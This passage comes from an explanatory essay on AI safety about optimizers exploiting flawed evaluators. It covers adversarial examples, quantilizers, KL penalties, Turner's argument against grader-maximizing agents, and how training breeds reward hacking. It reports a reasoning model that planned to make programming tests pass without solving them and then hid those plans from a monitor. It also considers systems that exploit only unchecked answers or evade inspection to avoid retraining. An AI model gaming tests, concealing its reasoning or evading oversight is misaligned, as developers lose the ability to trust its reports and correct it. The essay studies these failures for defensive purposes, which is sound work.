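Retraining with the fooling pictures under their own label didn't protect the digit classifier, even after fifteen rounds. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier also gave the fooling label to 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of drawing network. It had learned to spot the drawing method, so a search that drew differently might still have succeeded. These classifiers are more than a decade old,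 but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reported in 2023 that there was still no effective defence against unrestricted inputs outside toy settings.

Engineers run the same risk when they can't afford to test many new designs. In offline model-based optimization, they train a predictor on designs they have already tested, search for the design with the highest predicted performance, and build it. Suppose a model aircraft with wings x metres long flies 4x − x² kilometres, and the engineers have tested wings between 1 and 1.5 metres. A straight-line predictor, 1.5 + 1.5x, is off by at most 0.07 kilometres in that range. If the search considers wings of up to 4 metres, it picks 4, where the predicted distance is 7.5 kilometres and the true distance is 0. Small changes to a design never change the predicted distance by much. The predictor fails because the search went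 far beyond the tested designs.

### What carries over

An attacker with more freedom can do anything an attacker with less freedom can. If small changes to a picture fool a classifier, an attacker who may submit any picture can fool it too. But other pictures may still fool a classifier that resists small changes, so a certificate for small changes is no evidence about an unlimited search.

For an optimizer, even the first inference needs a condition, because a wider search may also add a good option that outscores the bad one, as in the medicine example. A failure under small changes therefore proves that an unlimited search includes an option the evaluator misjudges, but not that an optimizer will return that option.

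A certificate protects against an optimizer that can't leave the certified region, because the proof covers every input in that region, whatever the purpose of the search. If a program may only move each shift in an approved hospital rota by up to 15 minutes, a guarantee for changes of that size covers every rota it can propose. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes forms of smoothing that certify regions extending farther in some directions than in others. These regions could suit such edits better, but each one still surrounds a given input.

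### Capping how much more likely an option becomes

Best-of-n can make an option at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy, and this limit doesn't depend on any measure of distance between options. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a method on a limit of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her quantilizer, which ranks the options by score and then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 it is the base policy, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximizer.

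To see why harm stays limited, let D(a) be the base policy's probability of option a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer goes down the ranking and multiplies each base probability by 1/q until its probabilities add up to 1. The last option it reaches may get a smaller share, and everything below gets nothing. So for every option,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that option a does and the evaluator misses, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

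Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base policy's. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the base policy's, however bad the evaluator is.

Suppose the base policy is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, and only one of them does any damage, worth £1 million. The base policy's expected damage is £1,000. If the evaluator gives the harmful plan the highest score, a maximizer always picks it and does £1 million of damage, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it 1% of the time, so its expected damage is £10,000.

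Here the base policy's average harm is the reference, as the labelled picture was in the image guarantee, and the ratio Q(a)/D(a) replaces the distance set by the norm. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know which plans are harmful, but it does require confidence that the base policy rarely proposes them.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method has a better guarantee. If a method makes some option 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, all of the hidden harm might be in that option, and the method's expected harm would then be 1/q times the base policy's. Among methods that never raise an option's probability by more than this factor, the quantilizer has the highest average score, because it moves as much probability as it can to the top-scoring options. A method that sometimes picks an option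 the base policy never proposes has no guarantee.

Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 both make any plan at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy. If scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's choice scores 1.75 standard deviations above the base policy's mean on average, and best-of-10's scores 1.54. A comment on the post *explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n simpler and almost as good.

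### When the proof fails

The proof only works if hidden harm is never negative. Suppose half of the base policy's plans have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The base policy's average hidden harm is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only harmful plans and average 10. Carey proved that if hidden benefits can't exceed c and the base policy's average hidden harm is at most k, the quantilizer's average is at most (k + (1 − q)c)/q. In this example k is 0 and c is 10, so the limit is 10, which the quantilizer reaches if it picks only harmful plans.

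If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only copying the base policy has any guarantee. The post *when to use quantilization* argues that this assumption is right for a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions may have complicated effects far into the future. It leaves open whether useful narrower tasks would meet Taylor's condition.

Repeated choices weaken the limit too. If a system quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of steps can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. Applying the limit once to the whole plan avoids this multiplication, but the system then can't run a new search in response to events. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

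A plan may also start its own search, for example by running a program that maximizes the same score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely delegate in this way if the base policy is very unlikely to do so. This protection would be weaker for a base policy that often writes and runs optimization programs as part of ordinary work.

### Why a cap on KL divergence is weaker

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio Q(a)/D(a). If no ratio exceeds 1/q, the average can't exceed log(1/q), so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 stays within 2.3 nats of the base policy. But a policy can stay within that limit and still make one option far more likely than the base policy does, because an average can be small when a few of its terms are large.

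Suppose the base policy proposes a disastrous plan once in a billion times. If a new policy proposes it with probability δ and otherwise behaves like the base policy, the divergence is

δ log(δ/10⁻⁹) + (1 − δ) log((1 − δ)/(1 − 10⁻⁹)).

This reaches 2.3 nats when δ is about 13%. The quantilizer would propose the plan at most once in 100 million times. If the plan does a billion units of harm and no other plan does any, expected harm is 1 under the base policy, at most 10 under the quantilizer, and about 130 million under the other policy. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case relies on the same gap, but in scores rather than harm.

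A KL penalty does limit the ratio if the scores have a fixed range. With penalty weight β, the ideal policy weights each option by e^(S/β), so no option can become more than e^((highest S − lowest S)/β) times as likely. For scores between 0 and 1, this limit is about 148 when β = 0.2 and about 5 × 10²¹ when β = 0.02.

*When to use quantilization* describes a worse case, in which a system always picks the single option with the highest total of score plus a bonus for being likely under the base policy. If the base policy gave that option probability p, the system has made it 1/p times as likely, and 1/p has no general upper limit.

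### What the cap costs

The cap applies to good plans as well as bad ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a system which copies a good person is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. For normally distributed scores, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Expected harm, compared with the base policy | Average score, in standard deviations above the base mean | Chance of a plan that the base policy proposes once in a million times |
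|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | up to 10 times | 1.75 | at most 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | up to 100 times | 2.67 | at most 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | up to 1,000 times | 3.37 | at most 1 in 1,000 |

Each tenfold increase in permitted harm adds less to the score than the one before, so there is usually a best q. Suppose a plan's true value is its score minus its hidden harm, and the base policy's average hidden harm is 0.05. The guaranteed average value is then −0.05 for the base policy, 1.25 at q = 0.1, and −2.3 at q = 0.01. A developer would need to know the base policy's average harm to find the best q, and that average would be hard to measure if the harm came from one plan in a million.

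Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control problems and games, each with a score that left out part of what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a program could collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. People attempted each task, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of those attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers on the true objective.

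Compared with imitating all the human attempts, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at making a one-legged robot hop forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. Pinball was the only one of the three that met the condition for the guarantee. A small q also leaves few examples to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 games in the pinball data is about four. A quantilizer that learns from examples therefore needs far more of them as q shrinks, while the permitted harm also grows.

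## Does it matter whether the system intends to fool its evaluator?

The limit on a quantilizer's expected harm holds whatever the planning system is trying to do, and RLHF can over-optimize a reward model without intending to deceive. Best-of-n has no model of its evaluator. But a capable AI system can predict how its evaluator will react to an answer and choose the answer for that reason. We can say that a system intends to fool its evaluator if it picks an option because it expects a high score, even though its own information indicates that the option is worth little. A system can meet this definition without being conscious or malicious.

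The hospital with the long waiting list could use either of two planners. Both correctly predict that removing everyone who misses a phone call would shorten the list without treating anybody. The first planner ranks plans by how many patients it expects the hospital to treat, so it rejects the plan. The second ranks plans by the score it expects from the evaluator, which only counts the names on the list, so it chooses the plan. If neither planner had thought of removing names, both might have proposed hiring two nurses, and nobody could have told them apart.

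### Turner's argument

Many proposals for making AI systems do what people want have two steps, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in an interview as finding an objective that captures what humans want, then building a system that has internalized it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued against this approach in several essays in 2022, and *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* restates his case.

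Turner's running example is a system that is supposed to make diamonds. Its designers can't count future diamonds while the system is still planning, so they use a grader, such as a very smart simulated person who estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. Turner points out that if training succeeds completely, and the system cares only about this grader's output, then it doesn't care about diamonds. It will make them only if no other plan it can think of gets a higher grade. He compares this to building a superintelligent system that wants only toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to get toasters is to make diamonds.

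He argues that the system will therefore search for the grader's errors, because it will try any available way to get a higher score. This is slightly too strong, since a maximizer returns a bad plan only if that plan outscores the good ones. But if the system understands the grader, it has a reason to look where the grader is likely to be wrong, since overrated plans are one source of high scores. It then searches much as an attacker would, although its objective is still only a high score.

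Turner is 95% confident that any such grader will give high scores to some inputs that have nothing to do with what its designers wanted to measure. One of his reasons is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A system that chooses among 10 actions at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. Even if the grader badly overrates only one plan in 10⁵⁰, it overrates 10⁵⁰ plans. His other reasons are that the system searching for errors would be superintelligent and that real tasks have no crisp definition of success.

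The count alone doesn't prove that a grader will fail. Overrated plans could become rarer as plans get longer, and a system might not find the ones that exist. A grader that gives 1 to a single approved plan and 0 to everything else can't be fooled, though its designers must already know the plan they want. Turner's claim is about the useful case, where the system finds a good plan that its designers couldn't have specified. He notes that nobody knows how to write a grader that would be safe to maximize, even for making diamonds or for copying a single strawberry and then doing nothing else. Because these goals are far simpler than human values, he concludes that the difficulty comes from the method rather than the goal.

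His alternative is a system that values diamonds directly. It would still compare plans, but getting a high grade would be a side effect of its planning. Similarly, someone who wants a fun evening may choose the plan that feels best, but their aim is to have fun, so they would drop a plan if they realized it felt good only because of a mistake. A system that valued diamonds and could reflect on its own thinking would likewise avoid ways of planning that tend to fool it, because being fooled would mean fewer diamonds.

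Turner also denies that the score used in training has to be the system's goal. Training adjusts a network's weights so that whatever computation led to a high score becomes more likely. He compares the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. He thinks people got their values in roughly this way, rather than by adopting a robust grading procedure as their only goal, and that this is the only known case of human-compatible values arising. The human case shows that minds can care about things other than evaluations, but it is a single case among minds with limited powers of search, so it is weak evidence about a system that can search much more widely.

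### The non-adversarial principle

Turner supports his argument with Yudkowsky's principle, from Arbital, that "we should not be constructing a computation that is trying to hurt us". Even if the computation never finds a way to do harm, running it wastes computing power. Similarly, a toaster's designer wouldn't build an element that heats the bread and then add a tiny refrigerator to cool it.

If a planner aims only for high grades, it will try to get them by any means, and the grader has to work to avoid being fooled. Improving the planner then makes the grader's job harder. In a system that aims to produce diamonds, the same improvement would make both planning and checking better, because both would serve that goal.

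The principle applies most clearly to a system whose chosen plans people intend to use. It need not rule out testing an evaluator with a deliberate attack, as Bukharin and colleagues did with their reward models, because a developer who trains an attacker for a test expects bad answers and nobody acts on them.

The principle is a rule about design, so it doesn't show how likely a particular system is to get past its evaluator. Someone could follow it and still want a robust evaluator in case the attempt to build a system with good values has failed, just as a bank checks its employees' accounts although it hopes that none of them steal.

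### Replies to the argument

Turner accepts that useful planning requires some way of ranking plans, because a system that never compares the predicted results of its options can't choose well in an unfamiliar situation. He objects to systems that optimize mainly or only for the grader's output, which doesn't describe a person who considers five plans and picks the one that sounds most fun.

But the internal ranking can be wrong too. Suppose the diamond-making system has learned a concept of diamonds that includes some very clear glass. Let V be the value that the system assigns to a plan and R the value that its designers would assign after seeing the results. The system maximizes V, so V now takes the place of the evaluator's score S, and the error is V − R. By its own standards the system has found an easy way to make diamonds, but by its designers' standards it has found and exploited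 an error. No part of the system is trying to fool another, but the system is still in conflict with its designers.

The designers of the first system need a grader that withstands every plan the system comes up with, even years later. The designers of the second need training to produce the right values, and those values must survive as the system learns and changes. Turner regards the second requirement as much easier, because values can be somewhat inaccurate without leading to disaster. Two people who love diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both produce diamonds. The comparison applies only if the errors in the system's values are this mild. If someone mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards the system for them, the system may come to value pictures.

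Baldo and colleagues repaired a reward model against known exploits, and a newly trained policy developed mostly new ones. Turner tentatively conjectures that problems such as the nearest unblocked strategy come from assuming that agents must maximize an evaluation of their plans. But the policies in Baldo's experiment were ordinary chatbots, and nothing required them to plan against the reward model. Training that reinforces high scores was enough to make new exploits replace the old ones, so building systems that don't aim at evaluations wouldn't prevent this.

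A system that cares about the right thing can also choose a bad plan by accident. For example, it may want to shorten waiting times but overestimate how much a new booking program would help. It differs from a system that wants a high score in how it responds to better information. An independent check of the program would help it shorten waiting times, so it has a reason to ask for one. A system that wants a high score benefits from a check only if the check raises its score, and otherwise has a reason to avoid it.

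How often accidents happen depends on how widely the system searches. Turner argues that people usually consider only a few plans, which come from their experience and are rarely designed to fool them. Suppose a system considers three plans for each decision, and one in a million of its proposals is disastrous but looks excellent. If it makes 1,000 decisions a day, it will come across such a plan about once every 11 months. A system that does a million times as much thinking will come across about 3,000 a day, unless it can recognize them or has learned not to propose them.

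Human behavior offers evidence for both answers. People don't usually search for thoughts that would fool them, but they do join cults, fall for scams and talk themselves into harmful ideologies. Turner attributes most of these cases to other people who shape ideas to be persuasive. That explains scams better than it explains the mistakes of someone who sincerely tried to answer a hard question alone. If limited human thought sometimes leads to harmful ideas, a system that thinks as much as a whole society might reach them often, even if it has good values.

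It may help to rank plans softly, so that a higher score makes a plan more likely to be chosen but not certain. The ideal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β does this. Suppose the base policy proposes one disastrous plan once in a million times, and all other plans have the same score. If the disastrous plan scores 10β higher than the others, the policy chooses it 2% of the time. If it scores 20β higher, the policy chooses it 99.8% of the time. A soft ranking therefore protects against moderate errors but hardly differs from a maximizer when the evaluator makes a very large one. A quantilizer does better in this case because its choice doesn't depend on the size of the error.

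A last reply is that if systems that search harder for high-scoring plans are more capable, developers who avoid them may lose to developers who don't. Turner thinks that searching all plans would be wasteful, since a planner would have to work to consider the options most likely to fool it and then work more to reject them. This is a good argument against exhaustive search, which no real system could carry out anyway. It is less convincing against systems that search widely but selectively, which developers have strong commercial reasons to build.

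The argument is therefore a good reason not to make a high evaluation a powerful planner's only goal. Developers still need accurate evaluators, though, to score a system during training and to check what training has produced.

### How training could produce an attacker

Turner thinks trained agents probably won't end up caring mainly about their own reward. Training reinforces whatever led to a high score rather than inserting the score into a network as a goal. What it reinforces may be an honest solution, a habit such as writing long answers, or reasoning about what the evaluator will check.

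Suppose a model writes programs, and the evaluator passes a program if it gets through a set of tests. In 0.1% of its attempts, the model tries to get through the tests without solving the problem, and this works half of the time. In all other attempts it tries to solve the problem, and succeeds with probability h. Best-of-n with a large n returns some program that passes. The probability that this program is a cheat is the share of passing programs that cheat, or

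0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × h).

| Honest success rate h | Share of passing programs that cheat |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 98% |

Cheating stays rare on easy tasks because there are plenty of honest solutions. On tasks that are nearly impossible for the model, almost every program that passes is a cheat. The evaluator's flaw and the model's initial tendency to cheat are the same in every row.

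Reinforcement learning can then carry the tendency to cheat from one task to another, because it adjusts the same weights for all of them. Suppose training on the tasks in the third row raises the rate of cheating attempts from 0.1% to 33%, and the same rate then applies to the easy tasks in the first row. About 38% of passing programs on the easy tasks will be cheats, although the model could solve 40% of those problems honestly. This is an upper estimate, since real models may learn to cheat only where honest work fails.

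What a model carries over from one task to another matters as much as how often it does so. It might learn one trick, such as deleting a particular test file, which is useless wherever that file doesn't exist. Or it might learn a general method of reading the instructions, working out how the grader scores answers, and looking for a way to satisfy it. Training reinforces either one when it works. If developers train on many kinds of task with many different flaws, the general method works on more of them than any single trick does, so training should favour it. The policy's search then has most of the features that distinguish an adaptive attacker from a blind optimizer, even though the training algorithm is as simple as before and nobody asked for an attack.

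The training algorithm can favour this method only if the model sometimes tries it. A language model that has read many accounts of cheating on exams, software bugs and security flaws is likely to try it occasionally, whereas the small networks in earlier image experiments couldn't.

### Models that reason about their graders

Until recently this was mostly a theoretical possibility. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes shows why they chose an exploit.

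In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model being trained on programming tasks had written plans to make the tests pass without doing the work. In one case it considered making a checking function always return true. A second language model that read this reasoning detected the cheating more reliably than a monitor that saw only the first model's actions. When the researchers penalized the first model for such reasoning, it kept cheating but often stopped writing down its plans. The written plans fit the definition of intent better than the long answers and stock phrases that RLHF produces, because they mention both the test and the fact that the plan would get around it. But a model's written reasoning can leave out part of how it reached its answer, as it often did after the penalty.

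Cheating could also distort measurements of ability. For example, a model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Suppose a model honestly completes half of 10-hour tasks and 5% of 100-hour tasks, and passes another 45% of the 100-hour tasks by cheating. Its time horizon is 10 hours if cheating counts as failure and 100 hours if it counts as success.

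The calculation with h suggests one reason the gap could be so large. The model can rarely complete the longest tasks honestly, so cheats would make up most of its apparent successes on them, and a long horizon depends on those tasks. Neither number would measure how often the model planned its cheating, since a run can break the rules without any reasoning about the grader.

The OpenAI researchers' findings support the claim that optimization can produce systems that reason about their evaluators and act on that reasoning. They don't show that getting a high score is such a system's overriding goal, which Turner's argument assumes. A model may try to cheat on a difficult programming task and answer a medical question carefully an hour later. Researchers could learn more by telling the model that the grader has changed while keeping the task the same. Provided the model believes them, it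 is acting for the sake of the score if it changes its behaviour to suit the new grader, and not if it does the task as before.

### What changes when the search understands the evaluator

Intent most directly changes the number of attempts needed to find an error. Suppose one ordinary answer in a million happens to exploit a flaw in a test suite. A blind search needs a million attempts on average. A system that can list plausible weaknesses, each with a 1 in 20 chance of working, needs about 20, and if it can read the test code, it may need only one. The system can also reject unpromising ideas by predicting the evaluator's response, which takes computing power but no queries. Query limits would then give less protection than experiments with score-only attacks suggest, and logs of failed attempts might provide little warning.

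Reasoning also changes which exploits are feasible. The limit on how much best-of-n can raise an answer's probability still holds if the policy reasons before it answers, but the reasoning can make the base probability far higher. The earlier 30-token nonsense string, for example, had a base probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, so at a penalty weight of 0.02 it had to raise the score by 6 points to be worth using every time.

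Now suppose the model can work out the string, or find it in a file, and then copy it. If it looks for such strings in 1 of 1,000 answers and succeeds in 1 of 100 of those attempts, the whole route has a probability of about 1 in 100,000, because copying the string is easy once the model has it. Following this route every time moves the policy 11.5 nats from the base policy instead of 300, so a gain of only 0.23 points makes it worthwhile. The KL penalty is as strict as before, but reasoning lets the policy reach an answer that used to be out of range.

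Developers who rely on a base policy's low rate of harm therefore need to measure that rate with the reasoning and tools the system will have in use. A test on short answers without reasoning could estimate the rate at nearly zero when it is actually 1 in 100,000. For the same reason, MIRI's condition for quantilizers, that the base policy should rarely start a search of its own, becomes harder to meet.

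Repairs also affect the two kinds of system differently. If a policy has learned a single trick, blocking it removes the gain until further training happens to find another trick. A system that looks for weaknesses while it works can move to another one at once. Suppose a test suite has ten flaws, and the system finds each of them independently with a probability of 20% on any task. It then finds at least one on 89% of tasks. After developers repair five of the flaws, it still finds one on 67% of tasks, and with two left it does so on 36%. Someone who checks only that the system no longer uses the repaired flaws would conclude each time that the repairs had fully worked.

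A system may also respond to the repair process itself. The OpenAI model that hid its plans did so because training penalized visible ones, and this required no foresight. A system with situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is an AI and can tell when someone is training or testing it, could anticipate repairs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* lists this awareness, along with training incentives, as a factor that makes a helper system more likely to be exploited. It matters most for tools that provide no training signal, such as those that inspect a network for a hidden goal. An optimizer with no model of such a tool has little reason to evade it, but a system that expects a bad verdict to lead to its retraining might try to.

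The best test of an evaluator described earlier was to train a policy against it while independent judges checked some of the answers. This test works if the policy's exploits appear wherever they raise the score. It is weaker evidence if the policy can tell which answers will be checked, because the policy may then exploit the evaluator only on the others. A developer would then have to make the checks hard to predict, or compare the system's answers when it is obviously being tested with its answers in ordinary use.

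Intent doesn't make every exploit worse, however. A dangerous dose of medicine does the same harm whether it was ranked first because of a reward model's bias or a deliberate plan. Developers who fix a shared weakness, such as a test file that the model can edit, stop both deliberate attacks and ordinary optimization from exploiting it. Understanding the evaluator lets a system find existing errors sooner and with fewer signs that it is searching, but doesn't create new errors.
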